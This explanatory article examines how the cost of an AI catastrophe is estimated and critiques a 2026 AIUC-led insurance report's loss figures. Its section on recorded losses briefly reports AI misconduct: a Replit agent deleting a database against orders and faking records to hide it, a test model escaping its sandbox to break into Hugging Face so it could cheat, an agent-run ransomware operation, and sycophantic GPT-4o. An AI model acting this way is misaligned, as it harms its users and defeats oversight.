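# The economic cost of an AI catastrophe: direct damage compared with losses from insurance withdrawal, slower adoption and investor retreat

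## What is being measured when an AI disaster is given a cost?

The economic cost of an AI catastrophe is the wealth that a severe failure or misuse of artificial intelligence destroys, plus the output and income lost as a result. Part of the cost falls on those the event hits directly. The rest falls on others, often later, as suppliers run short, insurers stop covering AI, firms put off using it and investors sell. This second part may be much larger than the first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, led the report.

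No AI event has yet done damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so every estimate of the cost comes from scenarios, economic models and comparison with other disasters. The estimates differ partly because "the cost" can mean ruined property, lost production or a fall in the stock market.

### Direct damage and indirect loss

Suppose an AI system running a car-seat factory fails and wrecks machinery that costs $4 million to replace. The factory is idle for a month and loses $6 million of value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys). Carmakers that rely on the seats lose $5 million of production. Other manufacturers hear of the accident and cancel AI projects that would have raised their output by $25 million over the next two years.

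*Direct damage* is the harm done by the event itself: deaths and injuries, destroyed property, stolen money, repair costs and stoppages among those hit. In the factory example, this is $10 million. *Indirect loss* is output or income lost because the disruption spreads to others, such as the carmakers, or because others change what they do, such as the manufacturers that cancelled. This is $30 million. The *loss multiple* is the total loss divided by the direct damage, both measured for the same event, place and period. This is $40 million divided by $10 million, or 4.

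All these sums are measured against a *baseline*, the path the economy would have followed without the accident, which nobody can observe. The $25 million gain lost from the cancelled projects is based on a guess that they would have gone ahead and worked. If only half of that gain would have come without the accident, the indirect loss drops to $17.5 million and the multiple to 2.75.

The line between direct and indirect losses is partly a matter of convention. PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect losses*, a reference page for people who work on disaster risk, counts deaths and physical damage as direct and declines in output or revenue as indirect. On that definition, the factory's own idle month is an indirect loss, so the direct damage falls to $4 million and the same accident has a multiple of 10. The wider definition, which counts the idle month as direct damage, suits AI better because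 a software failure can halt thousands of firms without physically damaging anything. But a multiple from studies of earthquakes or floods may then not be comparable with one for an AI failure.

Economists who study natural disasters have long wanted estimates of both direct and indirect losses. Hallegatte, in *The Economics of Natural Disasters*, argues that the value of what a disaster damaged or destroyed is not enough to show how serious it was, and that estimates of indirect loss are crucial to judging its effect on welfare. The two kinds of loss also call for different remedies. Hallegatte (2015), in *The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters*, separates measures that reduce the direct impact from those that build resilience, meaning the capacity of the rest of the economy to cope. For the car-seat factory, a better safety test would reduce the direct impact, and a second supplier of seats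 would build resilience.

### Stocks, flows and double counting

Estimates of disaster losses often mix destroyed wealth, lost gross domestic product (GDP), falls in share prices and insured losses. These quantities differ in kind, and they overlap.

Destroyed wealth is a stock. The *Disaster Assessment Training Manual* from ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, defines a stock as a magnitude measured at a point in time and a flow as a rate per unit of time. A stock can be priced in more than one way. The manual values assets after depreciation and wear, and cautions that using current replacement cost tends to inflate the figure. If the factory's old machines were worth $2 million and new ones cost $4 million, the owner has lost $2 million of wealth but needs $4 million in cash to replace them.

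GDP is a flow, the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. The idle month lowers GDP by $6 million and building replacement machines raises it, but the destruction of the machines does not in itself lower it. A thief who empties a bank account moves money without reducing production. A death affects GDP only through the person's lost work, which is one reason GDP is a poor measure of a disaster that kills people.

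Stocks and flows overlap because an asset is worth what it will earn. A machine that would earn $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million to a buyer who wants a 10 percent return. If it burns and nobody replaces it, the loss can be measured as the $10 million machine or as the lost income, which is also worth $10 million today. An estimator who adds the two counts the same loss twice and gets $20 million. The loss is still $10 million if the owner buys a new machine for $10 million after a year. It then consists of that payment and one year's missing income, both a year away, which are worth $9.09 million and $0.91 million today when discounted at 10 percent.

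The car-seat factory mostly avoids this problem. Its idle month costs $6 million mainly because staff and machines that the accident didn't harm have nothing to do, and the price of the wrecked equipment doesn't include their lost production. Hallegatte makes the same point about whole economies, where supply-chain problems can cut the output of capital that the disaster didn't damage.

A fall in share prices is a revaluation of expected profits. Suppose investors expected the company that made the failed AI system to earn $10 million a year, and now expect $8 million. If they require a 10 percent return, the company's shares fall in value from $100 million to $80 million. The $20 million loss is the present value of $2 million a year in future profit, not destroyed property. Profit is part of GDP, so a forecast of lost GDP that looks far enough ahead already includes this loss. Shares can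 also fall because investors have become more nervous and want a higher return. Either kind of fall may do real harm later, if shareholders spend less or companies cannot raise money, but that harm should be counted as lost output.

Two state laws on AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1423 Loss of equity* (2026), do not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to or loss of property. California's legislators added the exemption while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

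Insured loss is the part of a loss that a policy pays. It shows who bears the damage and adds nothing to it. If the factory's insurer pays $5 million of the $10 million, the insurer is $5 million poorer, the factory is better off by the same amount, and the damage is still $10 million. A careless tally of the whole accident might look like this:

| Entry | Amount | Belongs in the total? |
|---|---|---|
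| Direct damage | $10 million | Yes |
| Lost GDP | $36 million | Only $30 million; the factory's idle month is already in direct damage |
| Fall in the AI maker's shares | $20 million | No; it prices future profits, which belong under lost output |
| Insurance payment | $5 million | No; it moves part of the direct damage to the insurer |
| Sum | $71 million | The true total is $40 million |

Estimators can also undercount losses. *Economic loss*, a paper on estimating flood damage, lists double counting as a pitfall, along with ignoring liabilities that arise after the disaster and losses that have no market price, such as lost leisure or damage to historic sites.

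### Country, period and baseline

Even when nothing is counted twice, an estimator's choices can change the answer severalfold. Figures in a footnote by Trout and colleagues show the effect of one such choice, the baseline. They start with a US GDP of $30 trillion and let it grow by 2 percent a year, which gives $36.57 trillion after ten years without AI. Adding a 5.4 percent gain from AI, the International Monetary Fund's upper figure, brings it to $38.54 trillion. If a disaster meant that AI contributed nothing for the whole decade, the loss in the tenth year would be $1.97 trillion measured against the baseline with AI, and zero measured against the baseline without it.

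The period over which a loss is counted matters as much. If the gain from AI would have arrived in ten equal yearly steps, the shortfall is about $0.2 trillion in the first year, about $3 trillion in total over five years, and almost $11 trillion over ten. (These figures come from an invented case and are not a forecast.) Trout and colleagues use *GDP at risk*, which is the cumulative shortfall over five years. This should be compared with five years of GDP, because a five-year sum always looks large beside one year's GDP. A longer period can also shrink a loss. If the carmakers work overtime in the spring and build most of the cars they missed in the winter, their $5 million loss nearly disappears from the figures for the year.

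The size of a loss also depends on whether it is counted for one country or for the world. If a foreign rival sells the cars that American carmakers could not build, the United States loses $5 million of production but the world loses very little. Published estimates are not always clear about whose losses they count. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of that outage at some tens of billions of dollars globally, while Trout and colleagues give some tens of billions as the loss to the United States. Both may be right, since "some tens of billions" covers a wide range, but dividing a loss from one source by damage from the other would give a meaningless multiple. Estimates may also use different years' prices. The cost of COVID-19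 to the United States appears as roughly $16 trillion in Trout's article and $20 trillion in the later report, which states it in 2026 dollars.

### How commercial insurance works

A business pays an insurer a *premium*, usually for a year of cover, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a *limit*. If the limit is $5 million, the car-seat factory bears the other $5 million of its $10 million loss. The insurer can afford such promises because few of its customers have an accident in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 factories, each with a 1 percent chance of a $5 million claim in any year. It expects ten claims a year, or $50 million, and charges each factory somewhat more than $50,000. If the accidents are independent, more than twenty claims will arrive in fewer than one year in 500, so the premiums and a modest cushion of capital are nearly always enough to pay the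 claims.

That calculation fails if all 1,000 factories use the same AI model and it goes wrong everywhere at once. Insurers use the term *accumulation risk* for the possibility that one cause will produce claims on many policies at the same time. If the shared failure has the same 1 percent chance, the average loss is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. Regulators typically require an insurer to hold enough capital for the worst year in 200, so this insurer would need about $5 billion in capital while collecting little more than $50 million in premiums. Few insurers could offer cover on those terms. The example is extreme, but many businesses do depend on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of business deployments.

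Insurers also buy their own insurance, called *reinsurance*, which passes part of their risk to other insurers. This lets them write larger policies and survive a year of heavy losses.

Whether an insurer must pay for an AI accident depends on the wording of the policy. A factory's policy, for example, may cover machinery breakdown and not mention AI. The insurer may then have to pay for an AI accident even though it never charged for that risk. This is called *silent cover*. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. An insurer can remove the doubt with an *exclusion*, a term stating that it will not pay for a given kind of loss. It can also sell *affirmative cover*, which names AI losses and states what the insurer will pay for them.

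A *backstop* is a government commitment to pay the part of a loss that exceeds what private insurers and reinsurers can bear together. American nuclear power has one under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays anything above that.

### How large is a catastrophe?

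In insurance, a catastrophe is a rare, severe event that costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with losses in the low tens of billions, though under strain. As a rule of thumb, they call risks above $50 billion *societal-scale*. Private markets can hardly insure such events, which might include a widespread collapse of infrastructure or a large bioterrorist attack. They add that many people in AI policy use "catastrophic" for what they call societal-scale, so two readers of the word may be thinking of losses that differ a hundredfold.

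American state law sets its threshold between these levels. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

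New York has changed its threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the earlier version, 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, which still circulates. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses California's figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first of these laws to require yearly independent audits. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets the threshold at 50 people or $1 billion. Most of the act applies from the start of 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

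A $1 billion loss is a hundredth of the $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues have in mind, and under the statutes only harm to people and property counts towards the $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data might qualify. But a failure that only stopped thousands of businesses from operating for a week could cost the economy many billions in output and, on this wording, perhaps never reach the property threshold.

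## Where does the claim of $100 billion in damage and trillions in lost output come from?

The claim appears three times in the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, and the wording differs each time.

| Part of the report | Direct damage | Lost output | Whose output | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key takeaways | About $100 billion | Several trillion dollars | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Extended summary | "Some hundred billion dollars" | Several trillion dollars | United States | Five years |
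| Part III, on catastrophes | No figure | Trillions of dollars | North America and Europe | Five years |

The extended summary gives the fullest version of the claim. Trout and colleagues present it as the worst case of what could follow if insurers are slow to understand the safety and reliability of AI agents, and they attach no probability to it. They assume the $100 billion in damage rather than predict it, and describe what a disaster of that size could cause. The version in Part III implies a smaller loss for the United States, because it spreads the trillions across two continents.

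The lost output would come from an economic slowdown after the damage, and the summary lists four possible causes: a sudden withdrawal of insurance, stalled adoption of AI by businesses, regulatory backlash, and investors pulling out. Part III describes how the first would lead to the second. Insurers that never priced the risk would rush to exclude it, and any remaining cover would become very expensive. Purchasing departments would refuse to approve AI systems without cover, so companies would freeze or reverse their use of AI. Trout and colleagues think that if the disaster is an accident, public hostility could set adoption back by a decade, and they compare this with nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

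The claim does not divide the lost output among the four mechanisms, and doing so would be hard. Suppose a bank drops an AI project because it cannot insure it. An economist could count the lost output under either insurance or adoption. If investors then mark down the shares of the company that was building the system, the same loss could be counted a third time. Estimating the four losses separately and adding them would therefore count some output more than once.

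### How large is several trillion dollars?

A low reading of "several" trillion is $3 trillion. If US GDP starts at $30 trillion and grows by 2 percent a year, the economy produces about $156 trillion in five years, and $3 trillion is 1.9 percent of that. The share is 1.3 percent for $2 trillion and 3.2 percent for $5 trillion.

This sum could come from a long, mild slowdown or a shorter, severe recession. Output might run 1.9 percent below its baseline in each of the five years, which many people would hardly notice. Or it might be 5 percent below in the first year, 3 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third, and then recover fully. Trout and colleagues do not say which they have in mind, although their talk of economic activity "seizing up" suggests something closer to the recession.

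The claimed output loss is also large compared with what economists expect AI to add. If the gain arrives in equal yearly steps, as in the earlier example, the International Monetary Fund's upper figure for AI comes to about $3 trillion over the first five years. Stalled adoption could therefore account for the whole loss only if AI added nothing during that time. If adoption stalled only partly, or the loss reached $5 trillion, explaining the loss would require either larger or earlier AI gains than the IMF assumed, or a fall in output that has little to do with using AI, such as a collapse in investment or lending.

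### The evidence behind the figure

Trout and colleagues publish no calculation for the trillions in lost output. In the extended summary, they support the figure with "cf." (compare) and references to two scenarios that the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2014 and 2015. Both concern cyber catastrophes, one of them an attack on the US power grid, and both predate AI agents. In Part III, Trout and colleagues write that five-year losses would reach the trillions in many plausible scenarios if AI catastrophes "are anything like" cyber ones. They call for future research to explore AI scenarios in detail.

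The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a fault in a widely used AI model might spread through the economy much as a fault in widely used software would. But it mainly covers how the damage spreads, and the claim depends on how people react afterwards. Trout and colleagues concede that "it's difficult to predict the exact mechanism" of that reaction, but maintain that most of the loss would come from a contraction in economic activity, made worse by insurers retreating.

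They also cite the aftermath of September 11, 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and much of the economy slowed. By their figures, in 2026 dollars, the attacks cost about $150 billion in all, less than three times the $56 billion in lost lives and destroyed property. The AI claim requires about $30 of lost output for every dollar of damage. The precedent shows that reactions to a disaster can cost more than the destruction, but it doesn't support a ratio ten times as high.

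Readers cannot check the figure or test how it changes under different assumptions, because none of the necessary inputs have been published. These are the baseline, how far and for how long each mechanism reduces output below it, how much the mechanisms overlap, and whether the government steps in. The last could matter a great deal, since Trout and colleagues say the recovery after 2001 might have been considerably slower without federal intervention.

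The claim of trillions in lost output is a small part of a long report. Most of the report describes eight components of a working AI insurance market, from shared incident records to claims handling. Trout and colleagues discuss insurance for catastrophes in their abstract but don't mention the trillions figure there.

### The $200 billion estimate

The report also contains a second, smaller estimate, and the calculation for this one is public. AIUC, the start-up behind the report, estimates that even without a disaster, a poor insurance market would slow AI adoption enough to cost the United States about $200 billion of GDP over a decade.

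The calculation begins with the IMF's work on AI and productivity. The IMF gives each country a score on its AI Preparedness Index, which measures how ready the country is to use AI and has a maximum of 1. The United States scores 0.77. In the IMF's model, AI raises productivity in proportion to this score, so a country that is better prepared gains more. AIUC did not have the full model. It took the predicted gain of 5.4 percent over ten years and scaled it by the change in the score:

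gain from AI = 5.4 percent × (new score ÷ 0.77)

The 5.4 percent gain is worth $1.97 trillion on the year-ten baseline of $36.57 trillion. AIUC then imagined one future in which weak institutions, including insurance, lower the score to 0.71, and another in which strong institutions raise it to 0.79.

| Scenario | Score | Gain from AI | Value in year ten | Change from today's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
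| Low readiness | 0.71 | 4.98% | $1.82 trillion | −$154 billion |
| Today's score | 0.77 | 5.40% | $1.97 trillion | None |
| High readiness | 0.79 | 5.54% | $2.03 trillion | +$51 billion |

The gap between the low and high scenarios is $205 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the two new scores, which are assumed. Each hundredth of a point on the index corresponds to about $26 billion, so halving the assumed change in each direction would halve the gap.

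AIUC assigns the whole 0.06 drop in the index to one component, Regulation and Ethics, because it believes this component best captures how insurers act as private regulators. The component makes up a quarter of the score. If it also runs from 0 to 1, weak insurance would have to lower it by 0.24 to lower the overall score by 0.06. That is almost a quarter of the full scale on which the IMF rates a country's regulation and ethics. Trout and colleagues cite no evidence that insurance has ever had such an effect.

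Of the $205 billion, $154 billion is the loss from low readiness measured against the current score. The other $51 billion, about a quarter of the total, is an improvement the country would miss if insurance stayed as it is or got worse. It makes sense to include both when comparing a good insurance market with a bad one, but subtracting the full $205 billion from a forecast that uses today's score would overstate the loss.

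The 5.4 percent gain is also uncertain. Trout and colleagues describe it in the main text as the most that AI would add ("up to 5.4 percent"), but in the footnote as the IMF's mainline estimate. If the true gain were half as large, the gap would shrink to about $103 billion. Scaling the gain linearly also assumes that small changes in the score have proportionate effects in a model that AIUC could not run.

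The last problem, unlike the others, makes the loss look too small. The $205 billion is the gap between two levels of GDP in the tenth year, but the summary calls it a loss "over a decade", which a reader would take to mean the ten-year total. If the gap grew in equal steps, from $20.5 billion in the first year to $205 billion in the tenth, the total on AIUC's own assumptions would be about $1.1 trillion, more than five times the stated figure.

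The two estimates are hard to compare directly because one is a five-year total and the other is a single year's gap. Over the first five years, the gap from weak insurance would total about $0.3 trillion, roughly a tenth of a $3 trillion catastrophe. The smaller estimate cannot be used to test the larger one, because it measures a gradual drag from poor insurance rather than a panic after a disaster. AIUC's method of adjusting a readiness score could not capture falling investment or a rush to sell.

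### Who wrote the report

AIUC insures AI agents, audits them and certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), its founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI company Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former McKinsey partner who had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The company raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders. AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

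The report lists 37 authors, four of whom work at AIUC. Others work for insurers (Generali and QBE), insurance brokers (Aon and Tysers), and universities such as Stanford, MIT and Edinburgh. Two work at AI laboratories: Matthew Botvinick at Anthropic and Adrien Ecoffet at OpenAI.

According to a note on the title page, each of the 37 listed authors contributed writing, research or review to one or more sections, but being listed does not imply that they endorse every claim or that their employers endorse any. The participation of Anthropic and OpenAI staff therefore does not mean that either company endorses the estimate of trillions in lost output. The note makes an exception only for the corresponding author, Cristian Trout, so he is the only one on record as standing behind that estimate. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC and was earlier a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI,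 according to *Cristian Trout*, a profile from MATS, an AI safety research programme. He works on how to steer the AI insurance market towards private governance, in which insurers act partly as regulators.

AIUC stands to gain if companies come to believe that uninsured AI is dangerous. So do the insurers and brokers whose staff helped, since they could sell the new policies. But the catastrophe figure is not simply a sales pitch, because covering $100 billion of damage would take 2,000 AIUC policies, each paying its full $50 million, and Trout and colleagues argue that private insurers could not carry a loss that large. They recommend that AI developers insure one another, with government backing. AIUC could more easily sell the rest of their programme, which calls for audits, technical standards and policies that name AI losses.

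### Press coverage and the sales objection

The Financial Times reported on the findings on July 14, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the story led with insurers' hidden exposure to AI and mentioned the catastrophe as a further danger. The legal cases it cited involved far smaller sums. In one, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million from Google, about a thousandth of the claimed $100 billion in damage, over false statements in AI-generated search results.

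PYMNTS left out some of the claim's conditions. It wrote that AIUC estimates an AI catastrophe "could cause around $100 billion in direct damages", which presents the starting assumption as a finding. It put the wider cost at trillions of dollars without mentioning the five-year period or the restriction to the United States, and it omitted regulatory backlash, one of the four mechanisms. The next day, the trade journalist Mark Rosanes was more careful, calling the $100 billion figure a risk scenario and not a forecast in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

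Both articles reported objections from unnamed insurance industry figures, who called the warnings overblown. Some saw the warnings as part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance products. According to Rosanes, the critics also pointed to AIUC's commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover. Dattani replied that legal liabilities had held back the use of AI at larger companies. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that businesses "cannot adopt AI" without knowing that someone has measured the risk and is managing it.

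His reply has some support. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders admitted they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90 percent wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it. These answers show that companies are nervous and want cover, but not how many projects would go ahead if cover were available, because a company may fear an AI system's mistakes even if someone else pays for them. Dattani's "cannot" is also too strong, since Trout and colleagues put the growth in business spending on frontier AI at over 300 percent in 2025, when very little insurance named AI.

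Others without AIUC's commercial stake have made parts of the same argument. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the oil trade to show the power of insurance. Tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload at most major ports without liability cover, and Iran's exports plummeted. This is good evidence that losing insurance can quickly stop a business that needs cover to operate. Most companies don't need cover to use an AI model, so the effects of insurers withdrawing would probably be less even, and greatest where contracts or lenders insist on cover.

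Dattani's defence concerns the demand for insurance, not the size of a catastrophe. The sales objection does not settle the size either, since a company can profit from a true warning. But AIUC's interest matters more for the trillions than for the $200 billion, because the trillions rest on judgement that readers cannot easily check. Anyone who doubts the $200 billion can replace the assumed scores and recalculate it in a few minutes. Checking the trillions would mean building a new estimate, starting with whether $100 billion of direct damage is plausible.

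## How large could the direct damage be?

The largest recorded loss in which AI played a known part is a theft of about $6.3 billion, and AI was used in one of several steps. Whether direct damage could reach $100 billion depends mainly on how far a single fault could spread and on the dollar value economists assign to human lives.

### Losses on record

Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum collect many of the known cases in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written for CyberCube, which sells risk analytics to insurers. The table below lists four of their larger cases and adds the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Binance figures are the exchange's own preliminary ones, reported in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

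| Loss | Amount | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft, October 2026 | $6.34 billion | Attackers used the exchange's internal AI tools at one step |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2026 | $1.5 billion | The company trained its model on pirated books |
| Tesla verdict, 2025 | $243 million | A driver was using Tesla's Enhanced Autopilot in a fatal crash |
| Fraud against the engineering firm Arup | $25.6 million | Scammers used AI to impersonate colleagues on a video call |
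| Cruise robotaxi accident, 2023 | $8–12 million | A driverless car struck and dragged a pedestrian |

How much of each loss is attributable to AI depends on what would have happened without it. The Arup employee distrusted the scammers' first message and paid only after a call on which every other participant was fake, so nearly all of that loss is attributable to AI. Anthropic paid authors because of how it had gathered books, not because its model malfunctioned, so the settlement is weak evidence of how much a failing AI system could destroy. A jury found Tesla 33 percent liable, but courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, so neither the full award nor a third of it measures the harm. Cruise was liable partly because people attempted a cover-up.

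The Binance theft is the hardest case to classify. The attackers compromised one engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used it and Binance's own AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets, and they emptied the wallets nine days later. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were conventional and that "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on AI and told the Oxford Union that it is aiding attackers across the industry (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, also expects AI to make such thefts worse.

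Zhao and Roberts describe a trend, which doesn't establish what AI contributed to this theft. If the attackers would have reached the two devices without AI, its share of the loss is zero; otherwise, AI was necessary for the whole loss. Nobody has shown which is true. The loss may also shrink, because Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or blocked. Recovering all of that would leave a loss of about $3.5 billion.

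AI's part in the most expensive incident is in doubt. AI agents have caused other incidents with much less human help, but the losses were small or nobody has estimated them. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li describes another agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. In July 2026, according to Laux and colleagues, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for information that would help it cheat on the test. The first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish came the same month.

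Even counted in full, the five losses in the table total about $8.1 billion, a twelfth of the assumed catastrophe. That total is a weak guide to the worst case, because the record is short and the technology is changing. AIUC calculates that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see the worst incidents becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Each use of AI may be getting safer even as the largest possible accident grows.

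### How one fault could reach many companies

About 3,900 frauds the size of Arup's would do $100 billion of damage. One fault shared across many systems might do as much, and this accumulation risk has several sources in AI.

Direct damage could spread widely because businesses rely on a small number of suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, and a flaw in any of these models could quickly reach every application built on it. A mild example came in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing people's delusions, and the company reversed the change a week later. Businesses can also lose access to a model. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before a dispute with the US government took it off the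 market until July 1. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in that time, but withdrawing an established model would affect many at once.

The suppliers share weak points too. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, provide roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on, so a customer who switches to another AI provider may still depend on the same data centres. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that would work on nearly all models, or on the software that connects agents to other programs. Agents can also start chain reactions by responding to one another, which Trout and colleagues compare to the flash crashes that occur when trading algorithms react to one another's sales. They add that the interactions observed so far have been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses.

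Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that compares AI with natural disasters. A flawed model can fail in every country and industry that uses it, whereas a hurricane strikes one region over a few days.

Several factors reduce the danger. Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup provider ready. Each provider also runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses than asbestos did. Security researchers, rather than criminals, found most of the known vulnerabilities. AI also helps fix them. Using Anthropic's Mythos model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

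Backups protect best against outages, which everyone notices, and much less against a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody switches away from a system that seems to work. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently like this. Many users switching at once could also overload a backup, and AI providers have yet to match the big cloud companies' record of reliability.

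Insurers can't easily work out how much of this risk they hold. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses a model such as Claude, but not what for. If the model worked badly for a week, a company that uses it to draft emails would lose little, while one that lets it approve payments might lose a great deal.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best benchmark for what one faulty update can cost. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used CrowdStrike's software. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the Fortune 500's direct loss at $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it gains if companies worry about them.

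Parametrix made the estimate using its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses and its records of past outages. It left out Microsoft, whose Windows system was central to the event, and judged that the outage had disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies. It then used a financial model to estimate each industry's loss. Parametrix lists revenues and losses by industry but not the formula that connects them, so outsiders can't test the model.

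The losses were uneven. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the press release that announced the estimate, gives an average loss of $44 million per affected company, with averages of $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that healthcare lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, and that the estimate adds lost revenue to extra expenses. Lost revenue can overstate the loss of value added, because companies often buy less when they sell less. The difference is smaller for an airline, which must pay for its crews and planes even when they are grounded.

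Parametrix expected insurance to pay between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion, or 10 to 20 percent of the loss. It based this on a ratio from past studies, not a count of claims. The ratio is low because large companies cover a large initial part of any loss themselves and buy limited insurance for outages. Gorelick (2024) reports that CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1 percent of what the Fortune 500 alone lost.

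Other totals are higher because the $5.4 billion figure excludes smaller businesses, public bodies and foreign companies, as well as the ripple effects on anyone who relied on the companies that stopped. This may explain why Trout and colleagues put the American loss at some tens of billions. Their evidence is thin, however, because they cite only two press articles, one of which has the $5.4 billion figure in its headline. A national total of $20 billion is plausible, but nobody has shown it. It would require losses of $14.6 billion outside the Fortune 500, nearly three times the losses inside it.

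If the 2024 outage had hit all 499 companies at the same average cost, they would have lost about $22 billion. For losses to reach $100 billion, the companies would have to lose an average of about $200 million each, more than four times the 2024 average. An outage several times as long might do that, or a somewhat shorter one that also stopped many smaller businesses.

Parametrix warns insurers not to base their models of future failures on the 2024 CrowdStrike outage alone. Software companies suffered relatively little in that outage because most of them run their cloud systems on Linux rather than Windows. About 700 of the technology businesses that Parametrix monitors reported interruptions that day, compared with 300 on an ordinary working day and more than 1,000 in some earlier outages. A failure at an AI provider could hit these software companies hardest, and then their customers.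 But CrowdStrike's update crashed whole computers. When an AI model goes down, the computers still work, and many people can do the job themselves if they still remember how.

### What insurance modellers have published

Insurance modellers have begun to classify AI disasters, but they have not yet published losses for them. Laux and colleagues sort the possible events into six families:

- Legal exposure from the way an AI system is designed, such as copyright claims over training data.
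- Bad output that a person then acts on. Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report of about A$440,000 in which an AI model had invented citations.
- Bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Physical harm, whether from a vehicle, a factory robot, a badly designed product or a biological agent.
- Hostile use of AI, such as the Arup fraud.
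- Failure in the AI supply chain, including the outage, corruption or withdrawal of a model.

They regard supply-chain failures as among the most systemic, since one event could affect every user of a model. But they give amounts only for individual cases and don't estimate what a catastrophe in any family would cost. Bolivar reports no loss figures from Gallagher Re either. The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM have described four loss scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) covers these scenarios but gives no amount for any of them.

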